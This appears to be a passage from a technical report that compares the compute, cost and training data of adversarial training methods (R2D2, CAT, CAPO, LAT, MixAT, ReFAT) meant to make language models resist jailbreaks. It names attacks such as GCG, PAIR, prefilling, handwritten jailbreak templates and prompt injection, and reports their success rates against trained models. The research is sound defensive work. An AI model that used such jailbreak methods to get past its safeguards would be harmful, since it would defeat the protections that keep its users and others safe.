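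| Paper's updates, repository's batch | 500 | 32 | 41.4 | 75 | 177 | 28.8 |

Two published timings give a range for the last column. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes to generate a GCG test case from scratch. At the standard 500 steps, which *MixAT* also uses for evaluation, five steps take about 12 seconds. The R2D2 update that Xhonneux and colleagues timed comes to 49 seconds per attacked case if the batch contained 32 such cases. That figure includes the time spent on the training losses and the benign examples.

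The readings with 500 updates and 32 or 64 attacked cases fall between 12 and 49 seconds per case. With 2,000 updates and 32 cases, each case would have taken 7.2 seconds, including its share of the weight update, although five GCG steps alone took Mazeika and colleagues about 12 seconds. Faster code could explain this, for example by storing the model's results for the part of the prompt that doesn't change. With eight cases in all, each case would have taken 115 seconds, almost ten times as long as the GCG steps. That reading can be right only if something other than the attack took up most of the 16 hours.

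The run therefore probably took between 41 and 83 million passes, which is 75 to 149 times CAPO's total and 177 to 353 times CAT's. Eight cases per GPU best fits the wording of the HarmBench paper and comes closest to the measured speed of GCG, but it doesn't match the repository's batch if Xhonneux and colleagues read that correctly.

The two accounts would agree if R2D2 added up gradients over four small batches before each weight update, a common way to save memory, but neither paper confirms this. The 500 updates would then contain 2,000 small batches of eight attacked cases each, or 32 cases per update. Multiplying 2,000 by 32 would count the factor of four twice, and the true total would be near 41 million passes.

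The two readings also imply different attack strengths during training. With 64 cases per update, each place in R2D2's pool received about 890 GCG steps over the run, compared with about 111 with eight (own arithmetic). A group that reimplements R2D2 as a baseline with eight cases in all may therefore train against a much weaker attack than the one used for the published model.

### GPU-hours for CAT and MixAT

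Xhonneux and colleagues measured a larger gap in time per update than in passes. An update took 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for both CAT and CAPO, a ratio of 490. Over all updates, R2D2 takes 1,256 times as long as CAT and 2,722 times as long as CAPO (own arithmetic). The larger gap in time is surprising because batching should make R2D2's passes quicker than CAT's, but R2D2 ran about 53 passes a second and CAT about 94 (own arithmetic). Running the whole batch of 256 on one GPU may have forced the code to score candidates in small groups.

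The CAT timing also looks too low for a whole run. At 3.2 seconds per update, 780 updates would take 42 minutes. *MixAT* reports retraining CAT on Zephyr 7B with the public code, which took 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s for 760 steps. That is 63 A100-seconds per step (own arithmetic), about 20 times the earlier measurement. Part of the gap may come from shorter inputs in the timed batch, communication between the two GPUs, or loading and saving data, which a timing of one update leaves out. Mazeika and colleagues report 128 A100-hours for R2D2, 9.6 times as many as this CAT run took (own arithmetic).

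For the same two methods timed on the same type of GPU, the ratio is 1,256 when extrapolated from two single updates and 9.6 when calculated from two finished runs. Finished runs are better evidence of how long a method takes in practice, though different groups ran these two with different code.

*MixAT* also reports times and estimated prices for several other methods on Zephyr 7B. I calculated the GPU-hours and seconds per step. The H200 is a newer and faster GPU than the A100. PAP-AT trains on paraphrased jailbreaks and uses no continuous attack.

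| Method | GPUs | Training time | Steps | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per step | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h 00 | 2,000 as listed | 128 | 230 | $192.0 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 | 760 | 13.3 | 63 | $20.0 |
| PAP-AT | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 | 300 | 5.7 | 68 | $8.9 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h 00 | 300 | 8.0 | 96 | $11.2 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 05 | 300 | 2.1 | 25 | $10.6 |
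| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 | 100 | 1.7 | 60 | $8.3 |

In this table, CAT costs more than MixAT, although MixAT runs the same continuous attack and adds paraphrases. This is because the CAT run has 760 steps and the MixAT run has 300. Each MixAT step takes about one and a half times as many A100-seconds as a CAT step. At 300 steps, CAT would take 5.3 A100-hours, less than MixAT's 8 (own arithmetic). On Qwen 2.5 14B, too, a CAT step takes less time (54 GPU-seconds, against 72 for MixAT), but the CAT run costs nearly twice as much. The claim in *MixAT* that the method has lower training costs than CAT is therefore true of the paper's own runs, but it doesn't show that a MixAT step takes less compute. The paper's other claim, that MixAT has the lowest training costs of all the methods, conflicts with the table, where LAT and PAP-AT both cost less.

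Comparing steps can also mislead in the other direction. On the same H200, a LAT step takes 2.4 times as long as a MixAT step, but LAT finishes first because it runs a third as many steps (own arithmetic). None of these figures shows how long each method needs to train, because the step counts are choices and a shorter run would have reduced any method's compute.

The price also depends on the hardware. The estimates work out to $1.50 an hour for an A100 and about $5 for an H200. On Zephyr, MixAT costs about the same on either GPU. On Llama 3 8B, the same method with the same 300 steps costs $21.9 on three A100s and $8.3 on one H200. This 2.6-fold difference is larger than most of the price differences between the continuous methods. The table compares CAT on A100s with LAT on an H200, so the difference in their prices reflects both the method and the hardware.

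MixAT's training took 7.7 times as long with GCG samples as without them on Zephyr and on Llama 3, each on one H200, and 8.1 times as long on Qwen 2.5 14B, on two H200s (own arithmetic). Each comparison used the same codebase and type of GPU, so these ratios show how much time the token search adds. They agree with the paper's eightfold figure, not with its fivefold one.

### The ratios for LAT

Counting compute in passes, Sheshadri and colleagues report that R2D2 takes 6,558 times as much as refusal training and their full method takes nine times as much. Dividing the two gives 729, which they round to "over 700x". An attacked example takes 2,574 passes under R2D2, including the update, and four under refusal training, so the attack alone accounts for a factor of only about 640. Leaving chat data aside, the R2D2 run must have processed about ten times as many harmful examples as the refusal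 training run (own arithmetic). Part of the ratio therefore comes from a longer schedule, as in the comparison with CAT.

They counted passes by the method of Xhonneux and colleagues. If they also adopted the same R2D2 settings, their ratio has the same problem, and a run of 41 to 83 million passes would reduce it from 729 to between 182 and 365 (own arithmetic). An inflated pass count may also help explain why they found a gap of only about 36 times in GPU-hours, in addition to the batching that speeds up GCG's passes.

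Their training times are another reason for doubt. They ran R2D2 on eight GPUs and everything else on one A100 or H100. Every run finished in under 12 hours, so the R2D2 run used less than 96 GPU-hours. Each GPU would have needed to run at least 479 passes a second to complete 165.6 million passes in that time. The 20-minute GCG attack in the HarmBench paper would have run about 214 a second if it took 500 steps (own arithmetic). An H100 is faster than an A100 and might account for some of that difference. The ratio of 36 also counts A100 and H100 hours equally, so it could change if the two methods ran on different types of GPU.

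R2D2 took less than 96 GPU-hours, so a ratio of 36 implies that LAT took less than 2.7. The LAT run in *MixAT* took 1.7 H200-hours, which is the same order of magnitude, though on a different model. R2D2's estimated price is 23 times that of this LAT run (own arithmetic).

R2D2 uses 5 to 22 times as many FLOPs per training step as LAT, based on the classifier figures of He and colleagues (own arithmetic). This is the smallest gap between the two methods, and it is this low because R2D2 reuses each round of attacks for many training steps, while LAT runs new attacks at every step.

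Refusal feature adversarial training, the method from Yu and colleagues that removes the inner search, should take slightly more passes per harmful example than refusal training's four, because its only extra work is the forward passes that compute the average activations. R2D2 would take up to about 640 times as many passes per harmful example as refusal training (own arithmetic). Continuous attacks fall between the two, with CAT at about six times refusal training's count.

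### All the ratios in one table

The table lists the ratios by the pair of methods they compare. A ratio above one means that the first method costs more.

| Comparison | Ratio | Unit | Origin and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 to CAT or CAPO, one attack | 128.5 | Passes | Xhonneux and colleagues; 5 GCG steps with 512 candidates against 10 embedding steps |
| R2D2 to CAPO, whole run | 299.5 | Passes | Same paper, which gives 299; 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacked cases |
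| R2D2 to CAPO, whole run | 19 to 149 | Passes | Own arithmetic; 500 R2D2 updates with 8 to 64 attacked cases |
| R2D2 to CAPO, per harmful example | 108 | Passes | Own arithmetic; includes weight updates and benign data |
| R2D2 to CAT, whole run | 708 | Passes | Own arithmetic from the published totals; 698.5 with the slip corrected |
| R2D2 to CAT, whole run | 45 to 353 | Passes | Own arithmetic; 500 R2D2 updates with 8 to 64 attacked cases |
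| R2D2 to CAT, per harmful example | 69 | Passes | Own arithmetic; includes weight updates and benign data |
| R2D2 to CAT or CAPO, one update | 490 | Seconds on one A100 | Own arithmetic from timings by Xhonneux and colleagues; batches of 256 and 64 |
| R2D2 to CAT, whole run | 1,256 | Seconds on one A100 | Own arithmetic; same timings multiplied by 2,000 and 780 updates |
| R2D2 to CAT, whole run | 9.6 | A100-hours | Own arithmetic; finished runs by Mazeika and colleagues and in *MixAT* |
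| R2D2 to refusal training | 6,558 | Passes | Sheshadri and colleagues; Llama 2 chat |
| R2D2 to LAT | Over 700 | Passes | Same paper; ignores batching |
| R2D2 to LAT | About 36 | GPU-hours | Same paper; A100s and H100s count alike |
| R2D2 to LAT | 23 | Dollars | Own arithmetic from *MixAT*; R2D2 on A100s, LAT on an H200 |
| R2D2 to LAT | 5 to 22 | FLOPs per step | Own arithmetic from He and colleagues; classifiers, with attacks reused by R2D2 |
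| CAT to MixAT | 1.7 | A100-hours | Own arithmetic from *MixAT*; 760 steps against 300 |
| CAT to LAT | 2.4 | Dollars | Own arithmetic from *MixAT*; 760 steps on A100s against 100 on an H200 |

The ratio per attack is the most reliable, because it depends only on the number of steps and candidates, which either the sources agree on or the algorithm specifies. The ratios per harmful example are nearly as reliable, because they barely change whether R2D2 attacked 8, 32 or 64 cases per update. R2D2 takes 107 to 110 times as many passes per harmful example as CAPO, and 69 or 70 times as many as CAT (own arithmetic).

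The whole-run ratios of 299 and 708 are weaker. They assume a size for the R2D2 run that is probably wrong, and they include differences in training length unrelated to the attack. On the readings that fit the reported 16 hours, a CAT run still takes hundreds of times fewer passes than R2D2, but the ratio for CAPO may be under 100.

In completed runs, R2D2 used about 10 times as many GPU-hours as CAT and about 36 times as many as LAT. On current evidence, continuous attacks should therefore reduce GPU time and cost by a factor of tens, not hundreds.

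## Costs outside the training run

Before a training run, someone has to generate attacks, write harmful prompts and answers, and try out settings until some succeed. These steps can take more compute than the final run, and the amount differs between methods, so leaving them out can change which method appears to use less compute.

### Attack pools made in advance

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers with a variant of R2D2 that separates attacking from training. In each round they attack 200 examples with GCG and add the results to a pool. They then train on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest clean. The compute is the sum of two parts:

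$$C_{\text{adv}} = C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{search}}$$

The pool lets training reuse the attacks that the search finds. From the fourth round on, each round adds 200 attacks to the pool and trains on 800, so each attack is used almost four times on average in a long run and 2.8 times in a run of five rounds (own arithmetic).

He and colleagues used this variant as their R2D2 baseline and call the search "offline", although each round's attacks still target the model as it stands in that round. A trainer could go further and make the whole pool once, then train several models on it. If $M$ models share the pool, each one costs

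$$C_{\text{model}} = C_{\text{train}} + \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{M}$$

He and colleagues report that fine-tuning accounts for only 9.5 of R2D2's 331 trillion FLOPs per training example on Qwen 2.5 3B, and for 23 of 3,750 trillion on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how quickly the compute per model falls when the rest is spread over several models of the same size (own arithmetic, in trillions of FLOPs per training example).

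| Models sharing the pool | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 331 | 3,750 |
| 2 | 170 | 1,887 |
| 5 | 74 | 769 |
| 10 | 42 | 396 |
| 20 | 26 | 209 |
| *LAT, new attacks for each model* | *66* | *167* |

With a shared pool, R2D2 uses less compute per training example than LAT starting with the sixth Qwen model or the 26th Llama model. Because the comparison is per example, both thresholds would change if the runs differed in length.

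There is good evidence that reused attacks are less useful than new ones, which the saving doesn't account for. *MixAT* tests a static version of its method, with all attacks generated on the base model before training. Compared with the standard version, this raised the share of harmful requests for which at least one test attack succeeded from 12.5 to 25 percent on Zephyr 7B and from 25 to 52.5 percent on Llama 3 8B. The test set had 40 requests, so the increases are five and eleven requests (own arithmetic). The Zephyr increase could partly be chance, especially since the paper's main table gives 15 percent for the standard version, but the Llama increase is less likely to be. The paraphrases in MixAT don't depend on the model under training, so the loss of robustness probably comes from reusing the embedding perturbations.

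Attacks go out of date because training changes the model they were designed for. Howe and colleagues raised the number of GCG iterations from 8 to 64 over successive rounds because attacks of a fixed strength hardly ever succeeded against the later models. They also sampled recent and high-loss attacks more often. A pool generated entirely against the starting model would contain only the kind of attack that the model learns to resist first.

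A pool made on a different model may fit even worse. He and colleagues' pruned copies give some idea of how similar the two models need to be. They trained Pythia 1.4B to classify film reviews, using perturbations computed on a copy with some neurons removed, and then attacked the full model with GCG:

| Model that generated the training attacks | GCG attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.26 |
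| Copy without 25% of neurons, least important removed | 0.33 |
| Copy without 25% of neurons, removed at random | 0.95 |
| Copy without 50% of neurons, least important removed | 0.89 |
| No adversarial training | 0.97 |

Training on attacks from a poorly matched copy gave almost no protection. The match doesn't have to be exact, however, since removing the least important 25 percent improved robustness on a spam dataset, from 0.26 to 0.08. Text attacks may transfer better than activation perturbations, which are specific to one model's internal numbers. Even so, in the MixAT experiments, attacks transferred less well when adversarially trained models were involved.

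A trainer can compromise by refining attacks from a shared pool for a few steps against each new model. The compute for refinement then counts toward that model, and only the compute for the original search is divided by $M$. Whenever models share a pool, the robustness figure should come from a model trained on that pool, because combining the compute of a shared pool with the robustness of a model that had its own attacks would describe a method that was not tested.

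### Text written by other models

Sheshadri and colleagues used three language models to write their harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. Their compute column counts only the passes during fine-tuning, so it leaves out the compute used to generate this text.

The missing compute is easy to estimate. A model that stores its intermediate results uses about as much compute to write a text as to run one forward pass over the finished text. Each training example needs a prompt, a harmful answer and a refusal, so generating it takes about three forward passes. If refusal training takes four passes per example and LAT takes 36, as the reported ninefold ratio implies when chat data is left out, generating the text adds 75 percent to refusal training and 8 percent to LAT. The ratio falls from 9 to 5.6 if the trainer uses each example once, and to 8.4 if it uses each one ten times (own arithmetic).

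Text that is discarded also uses compute. If Sheshadri and colleagues kept one prompt in five after filtering (an illustrative number), each example would need seven forward passes, and the ratio for a single use would fall to 3.9 (own arithmetic). The ratio falls because adding the same compute to both methods always brings it closer to one.

MixAT needs paraphrased jailbreaks, which cost less than $1 per run to generate with a commercial model through an API. Subtracting GPU time from the totals in the cost table, at $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $5 for an H200, leaves about $0.40 for each run of PAP-AT, which trains on paraphrases alone, and about $0.20 for most MixAT runs (own arithmetic). The MixAT figure is about half as large, as expected, since MixAT paraphrases half of its harmful prompts. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the paraphrases account for 0.4 percent of the cost of the run.

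The compute used by an API call can't be worked out from its price, because the provider's model may be much larger than the one being trained. A comparison in dollars can include API calls, but a comparison in FLOPs has to leave them out or guess the size of the provider's model. The calls may also add to GPU time. If the GPUs sat idle while waiting for paraphrases, that would explain why a PAP-AT step took slightly longer than a CAT step on Zephyr, even though PAP-AT has no inner attack.

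A similar question is whether to count the work of writing prompts that a public dataset already supplies. Xhonneux and colleagues took their harmful prompts from HarmBench, so they did not have to write their own. Anyone else can do the same, which is a reason to leave this work out of the comparison. However, a trainer who needs harmful prompts in another language or on another subject would have to write them.

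### Attackers that need training

A developer can also train a language model as the attacker, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards successful jailbreaks. In self-play, the attacker and the defending model train at the same time, so the attacks adapt as the defence changes. This avoids the problem of outdated pools, but training the attacker takes additional compute.

In one attempt, the attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, a judge model decides whether the reply is harmful, and the trainer updates the attacker. If all the models are the same size, all the texts are the same length and the trainer updates all of the attacker's weights, the three forward passes take $6PD$ FLOPs and the update takes another $6PD$, for a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens. A whole CAT run, at 234,000 passes of $2PD$ each, uses as much compute as 39,000 such attempts (own arithmetic).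 Training an attacker that needs more attempts than that takes more compute than the entire CAT run.

Self-play also updates the defender, which brings the total to $18PD$ per attempt. Counting only the defender's replies and updates would miss 56 percent of that total (own arithmetic), which comes from writing the attacks, training the attacker and running the judge.

The same count applies to training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Each attempt probably takes more compute, because an AI agent may read long pages and take several actions before anyone can tell whether the attack worked. A useful report of this compute would include the number of attempts, the average tokens per attempt, and the sizes of the attacker and judge models.

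Like a pool, a trained attacker can serve several models, and it can also write new prompts for each one, using about one forward pass per prompt. However, it may have specialised in weaknesses of the old model that the new one doesn't share, and further training against the new model would count towards that model's compute.

### Tuning and evaluation

Xhonneux and colleagues report using at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments. Their timings imply that a CAT run takes 42 minutes and a CAPO run 19 minutes, so the total equals about 2,750 CAT runs. If a CAT run instead takes the 13.3 A100-hours that the MixAT group needed to retrain CAT, the total equals 143 runs (own arithmetic, treating all GPU-hours alike). The total presumably includes several models, ablations and evaluation attacks, so only part of it went to finding good settings.

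He and colleagues estimate that their whole project took about 800 GPU-hours on three types of GPU. Dividing that total by the 18 adversarially trained classifiers in their main comparison and on the two extra datasets gives about 44 GPU-hours per classifier (own calculation).

Continuous attacks need this search because they have settings that refusal training lacks. Sheshadri and colleagues swept the perturbation bound in all their experiments and tried several choices of layers. They also tried combining R2D2 with LAT but gave up because training was unstable. Their ninefold ratio covers one run with the chosen settings. If they tried ten bounds with a full run for each, the sweep would use 90 times as much compute as one refusal training run, and a single R2D2 run would use 73 times as much as the whole sweep (own arithmetic). Tuning is therefore unlikely to reverse the order of LAT and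 R2D2 in a pass count. It could easily reverse a gap as small as the 1.7-fold difference in A100-hours between MixAT and CAT.

Choosing between settings also requires evaluation, which can use as much compute as training. At 20 A100-minutes per GCG test case, testing a model on 40 prompts takes 13.3 A100-hours, the same as the retrained CAT run. Training and testing a model for each of five values of $\epsilon$ takes 133 A100-hours, slightly more than the 128 of the published R2D2 run (own arithmetic). The comparison favours R2D2 because it omits any tuning and testing that Mazeika and colleagues did. An attack that needs less compute could screen the settings first, but it might select a model that resists only that attack.

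The cost of a LAT training run does not include the tuning needed to match the released model's robustness. The MixAT group retrained LAT on Llama 3 8B for $7.1 using the public code, but could not reproduce the robustness of the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. At least one test attack succeeded on 67.5 percent of harmful requests against the retrained model, compared with 40 percent against the released one. The group also found LAT hard to tune on Zephyr, where more robustness quickly brought more refusals and lower benchmark scores.

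### Marginal cost and total cost

The marginal cost is what one more robust model costs a developer who already has the code, the data and good settings. The total cost includes everything it took to get there. With $M$ models trained, the cost per model is

$$C_{\text{model}} = C_{\text{run}} + C_{\text{repeat}} + \frac{C_{\text{once}}}{M}$$

Here $C_{\text{repeat}}$ covers the outside work that a trainer must redo for every model, and $C_{\text{once}}$ covers work done once for all of them. The marginal cost leaves out the last term. The total cost for all $M$ models is $M$ times the full expression.

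The argument for using marginal cost is that most users of a method never repeat its development. A research project's total cost also includes ablations, failed ideas and evaluations for the paper, so counting all of it against the method would penalise groups that study their methods carefully. The total also depends on the researchers' skill and luck. Marginal cost is the right figure for a company that often retrains similar models and wants to know how much adversarial training will add to the cost of each one.

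The argument for counting total compute is that a method's settings are part of the method, so the compute used to find them should count too. Counting only the final run also favors methods that move compute out of it, for example by generating attacks in advance. Total compute is the right figure for a group deciding whether to develop a new method or adopt an existing one, and for judging whether a paper's extra robustness came from a better idea or from a longer search for settings.

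The disagreement is largely about how much of the work developers must repeat. They clearly must repeat some tuning. In He and colleagues' sweep, the best perturbation bound for LAT was 0.5 on Pythia, 1.5 on Qwen and 1.0 on Llama, and the best layer to attack was 4, 8 and 4 respectively. The settings for their own method also changed between datasets on the same model. A developer with a new model would probably need a new sweep, so the marginal cost should include it. MixAT's settings may carry over better, because its developers made most of their design choices on Zephyr and still got robust models from the Llama and Qwen families.

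| Cost | Include in marginal cost | Include in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attack pool | Only refinement against the new model | The whole search |
| Generated prompts and answers | Only text written for the new model | All text, including discarded drafts |
| Trained attacker | Further training against the new model, and its new prompts | All attempts, including the judge's passes |
| Sweep of settings | In full if the best settings change between models | Every run in every sweep |
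| Evaluation attacks | Those needed to choose and check the new model | All of them |

How CAT compares with R2D2 depends heavily on $M$. Suppose a developer spent the full 1,904 GPU-hours on CAT once and then 13.3 on each model, with no further tuning. A single model would use about 15 times as much compute as one R2D2 run of 128 A100-hours. From the 17th model on, CAT would use less compute per model on average, even if developing R2D2 had used none (own arithmetic, again treating all GPU-hours alike). If each new model also needed the sweep of five settings described above, at 133 A100-hours, CAT would always use more compute than an R2D2 run that needed no tuning. If R2D2 needed even a small sweep of its own, CAT would again use less compute per model, given enough models.

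## Matching the adversarial and benign data

Two training runs can use equal compute but train on very different examples, so comparing them measures the effect of the examples as well as the method. In papers, a baseline that used "the same data" is usually one that used the same file of harmful prompts. Adversarial training alters those prompts during training, so the two runs' inputs can still differ in number and content.

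### What "same data" can mean

Five quantities can match or differ between two runs:

- Distinct harmful prompts are the requests in the file before anyone alters them. More of them usually means more topics and phrasings.
- Attacked inputs are the altered prompts that reach a weight update. A run that visits a prompt five times normally trains on five different alterations of it.
- Target answers are the refusals that the model learns to give and the harmful answers that it learns to avoid.
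- Benign examples are ordinary chat data, sometimes with harmless requests that look harmful.
- Tokens seen are the total length of everything the model reads, after the trainer has cut off long texts.

CAT and CAPO, two training methods from the same paper, used very different amounts of adversarial and benign data. Both used HarmBench's training prompts and one fixed refusal. CAPO made 20 rounds through the prompts and CAT made five, so CAPO trained on 3.7 times as many attacked inputs. But it cut texts off at half the length, so it trained on at most 1.8 times as many tokens from harmful examples. CAT trained on over 40,000 benign examples and CAPO on none (own arithmetic). Xhonneux and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3, a small chat model, against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. PAIR succeeded 40 percent of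 the time after CAT, the same as before training, and 0 percent after CAPO. The methods differed in loss, benign data and number of attacked inputs, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

The next table gives the quantities for the main methods, including refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), in which Yu and colleagues remove one direction from the activations instead of searching for an attack. The counts for R2D2, CAT and CAPO are this report's own calculations from batch sizes, updates and epochs. R2D2's range covers 8 to 64 attacked cases per update.

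| Method | Distinct harmful prompts | Attacked inputs | Refusals | Harmful answers | Benign examples processed | Length limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, 500 updates | 180 to 504 | 4,000 to 32,000 | One for all prompts | One target string per test case | 112,000, at 224 per update | Not stated |
| CAT | About 1,250 | 6,240 | One for all prompts | One per prompt | 43,680 | 256 |
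| CAPO | About 1,150 | 23,040 | One for all prompts | One per prompt | None | 128 |
| LAT | Not stated | Not stated | Written for each prompt | Written for each prompt | UltraChat, number not stated | Not stated |
| ReFAT | 5,000 | About 2,500 | One per prompt | None | 5,150 | 512 |

R2D2's figure depends on whether the trainer brings in new requests when it resets part of the pool. If a reset changes only the attack text, the run uses the same 180 requests throughout. If it also brings in new requests, nine resets of 36 cases add up to 324 more before training ends.

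The CAT and CAPO figures are based on the assumption that each epoch visits every harmful example once. They probably describe the same set and differ because of how the trainer filled the batches. Copying CAT's benign mix takes seven benign examples per harmful one, because the setting is 0.875, although one passage in the paper's appendix explains that setting as eight to one.

ReFAT attacks only half of its harmful batches, because Yu and colleagues found that this best balanced safety on plain and altered requests. It leaves the other 2,500 or so harmful prompts unaltered. The benign set combines 5,000 chat examples from UltraChat with 150 from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound risky, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

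The number of prompts also doesn't measure their variety. Most harmful training prompts, for example, lack polite phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues reworded the HarmBench requests politely and put them to several models. The published R2D2 model, which GCG could not break on any of their 40 test prompts, answered 12.5 percent of the polite versions. Mistral 7B trained with CAT answered 15 percent, down from 42.5 percent before training. So training on 1,000 prompts in one grammatical form may protect a model less than training on 1,000 in many forms.

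### Control runs that separate prompts from attacks

Suppose a developer gives refusal training and CAT the same 1,250 prompts for five epochs. Refusal training repeats each prompt unchanged, while CAT perturbs it differently in each epoch to attack the current model. The developer can't give refusal training these perturbed inputs in advance because CAT generates them as it trains. The prompts therefore match, but the attacked inputs don't. That difference is partly what the comparison is meant to test, since CAT works by making new inputs. But the comparison can't show whether any robustness came from the prompts and refusals, from perturbing the input at all, from perturbing it in a harmful direction, or from updating the attack as the model changes.

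Three control runs can distinguish these, all using the same prompts, answers, benign examples, loss and number of updates as the full method. The table gives the pass counts per harmful example for CAT.

| Run | Change from the run above it | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Adds the prompts, refusals and benign data to the starting model | 4 |
| Random perturbation | Adds a disturbance of the same size in a random direction | 4 |
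| Shuffled replay | Points the disturbance in a direction that once fooled the model | 4 |
| Full adversarial training | Computes each attack against the current weights | 24 |

The random run should copy the length of each perturbation from a real attack, because an attack may stop short of the bound $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same length will probably have little effect. Llama 2 7B, for example, represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a random vector of that size typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed direction. The noise therefore typically moves the embedding less than 2 percent as far in the attack's direction as the attack does (own arithmetic).

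The closest experimental evidence comes from models that had already finished training. Yu and colleagues injected 99 random vectors and the refusal direction into each model's activations, all at equal length, and ranked them by how far they shifted the model from refusing towards complying. The refusal directions taken from the last few layers came close to the worst case. Direction therefore matters to an attacker, but nobody trained models on the random vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much robustness training on noise alone would give.

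Sheshadri and colleagues used untargeted LAT as a control between random noise and their full method. On Llama 3, it did about as well as the targeted version or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Both versions used the same prompts, so the harmful answers supplied to the targeted attack in training account for that gap.

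A replay saves every attacked input from an adversarial run and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on them. The trainer has to shuffle the saved inputs, because a copy with the same initial adapters that sees the same batches in the same order would repeat every update and end up as the same model. After shuffling, the attacks are no longer matched to the weights they were computed against. With prompts of 50 tokens and two bytes per number, all 6,240 perturbations from a CAT run on a 7-billion-parameter model take up only about 2.6 gigabytes (own arithmetic).

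Only replay matches the attacked inputs exactly, but it requires an adversarial training run to produce them first. It should lose less robustness than the static version of *MixAT*, because its inputs include attacks on early, middle and late versions of the model, not only the starting one. If a shuffled replay is as robust as the full method, other developers could train on the saved inputs with the same compute as refusal training. If it is much less robust, the inner attack has to run during training.

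### Training without attacks in the CAPO paper

As the no-attack control for CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Phi-3 with the same preference loss but left the embeddings unperturbed. They also tried training without attacks using NPO, a related loss that other researchers designed for removing knowledge from models. The table shows changes from the starting model in percentage points. MMLU and the two ARC tests are multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. I calculated the rows for ten-step attacks by subtracting scores in the paper's main results.

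| Model and training | GCG success | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, preference loss, no attack | −2.5 | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| Gemma, NPO, no attack | 0.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Gemma, CAPO, one-step attack | −62.5 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| Gemma, CAPO, ten-step attack | −52.5 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| Phi-3, preference loss, no attack | +2.5 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −5.9 |
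| Phi-3, NPO, no attack | −2.5 | −6.4 | −1.4 | −7.3 |
| Phi-3, CAPO, ten-step attack | −25.0 | −2.2 | +0.5 | −5.3 |

The test set had 40 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 2.5 points. After CAPO training without attacks, GCG broke Gemma on 27 prompts, compared with 28 before training, and Phi-3 on 11, compared with 10. After training with ten-step attacks, it broke Gemma on seven and Phi-3 on none. A sample of 40 can't rule out that training without attacks changed the success rate by roughly 20 points in either direction (own arithmetic, treating the two tests as separate samples), but that is far less than the 52.5-point improvement on Gemma from training with attacks. The paper concludes that the attacks are a crucial part of the method, and the evidence for this is good for CAPO against GCG on these two models.

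One reason not to draw a broader conclusion from this result is that the control may have been trained less hard than the attacked run. A model that sees only plain requests needs only a small change to reach the refusal odds at which the preference loss stops driving updates, while a model under attack must first recover the odds the attack took away. Anyone repeating the control should therefore retune $\beta$, which sets the target odds, instead of copying the value that suited the attacked run.

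The other reason is that the group tested the control only against GCG. Refusal training on plain prompts seems to help least against GCG and more against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, as the ReFAT experiments show. The control's results might have been different against PAIR.

### Refusal training on ReFAT's data

Yu and colleagues built their refusal training baseline by running their own ReFAT code with the attack switched off. They set the rate at which ReFAT removes the refusal direction to zero instead of 0.5 and kept everything else the same, including the 5,000 harmful requests, the refusals, the benign examples and the single epoch. They then attacked all the models with 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the results of three classifiers.

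The table gives ASR in percent for three of the attacks. "Handwritten" is a fixed set of jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared. The last column gives the drop in ASR from refusal training alone as a share of the drop from ReFAT (own calculation).

| Model | Attack | Starting model | Refusal training | ReFAT | Share from refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 | None |
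| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Handwritten | 7.1 | 7.2 | 5.5 | None |
| Mistral 7B | GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Handwritten | 72.9 | 15.3 | 6.5 | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 | 13% |
| Gemma 7B | PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.8 | 30% |
| Gemma 7B | Handwritten | 26.2 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 100% |

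On Mistral and Gemma, the data alone explains most or all of the gain against handwritten jailbreaks and very little of the gain against GCG. On Mistral, ReFAT gained 66 points over the starting model against handwritten jailbreaks, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples gained 58, so comparing ReFAT only with the starting model would overstate the method's effect. Llama 3 gained almost nothing from the data, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on similar refusals.

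The group also retrained R2D2 and CAT on the same data. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded 45.7 percent of the time against CAT, slightly more than the 43.4 percent against refusal training, so the embedding attack added no protection against PAIR beyond what the prompts provided. On the other two models, CAT roughly halved PAIR's success rate compared with refusal training.

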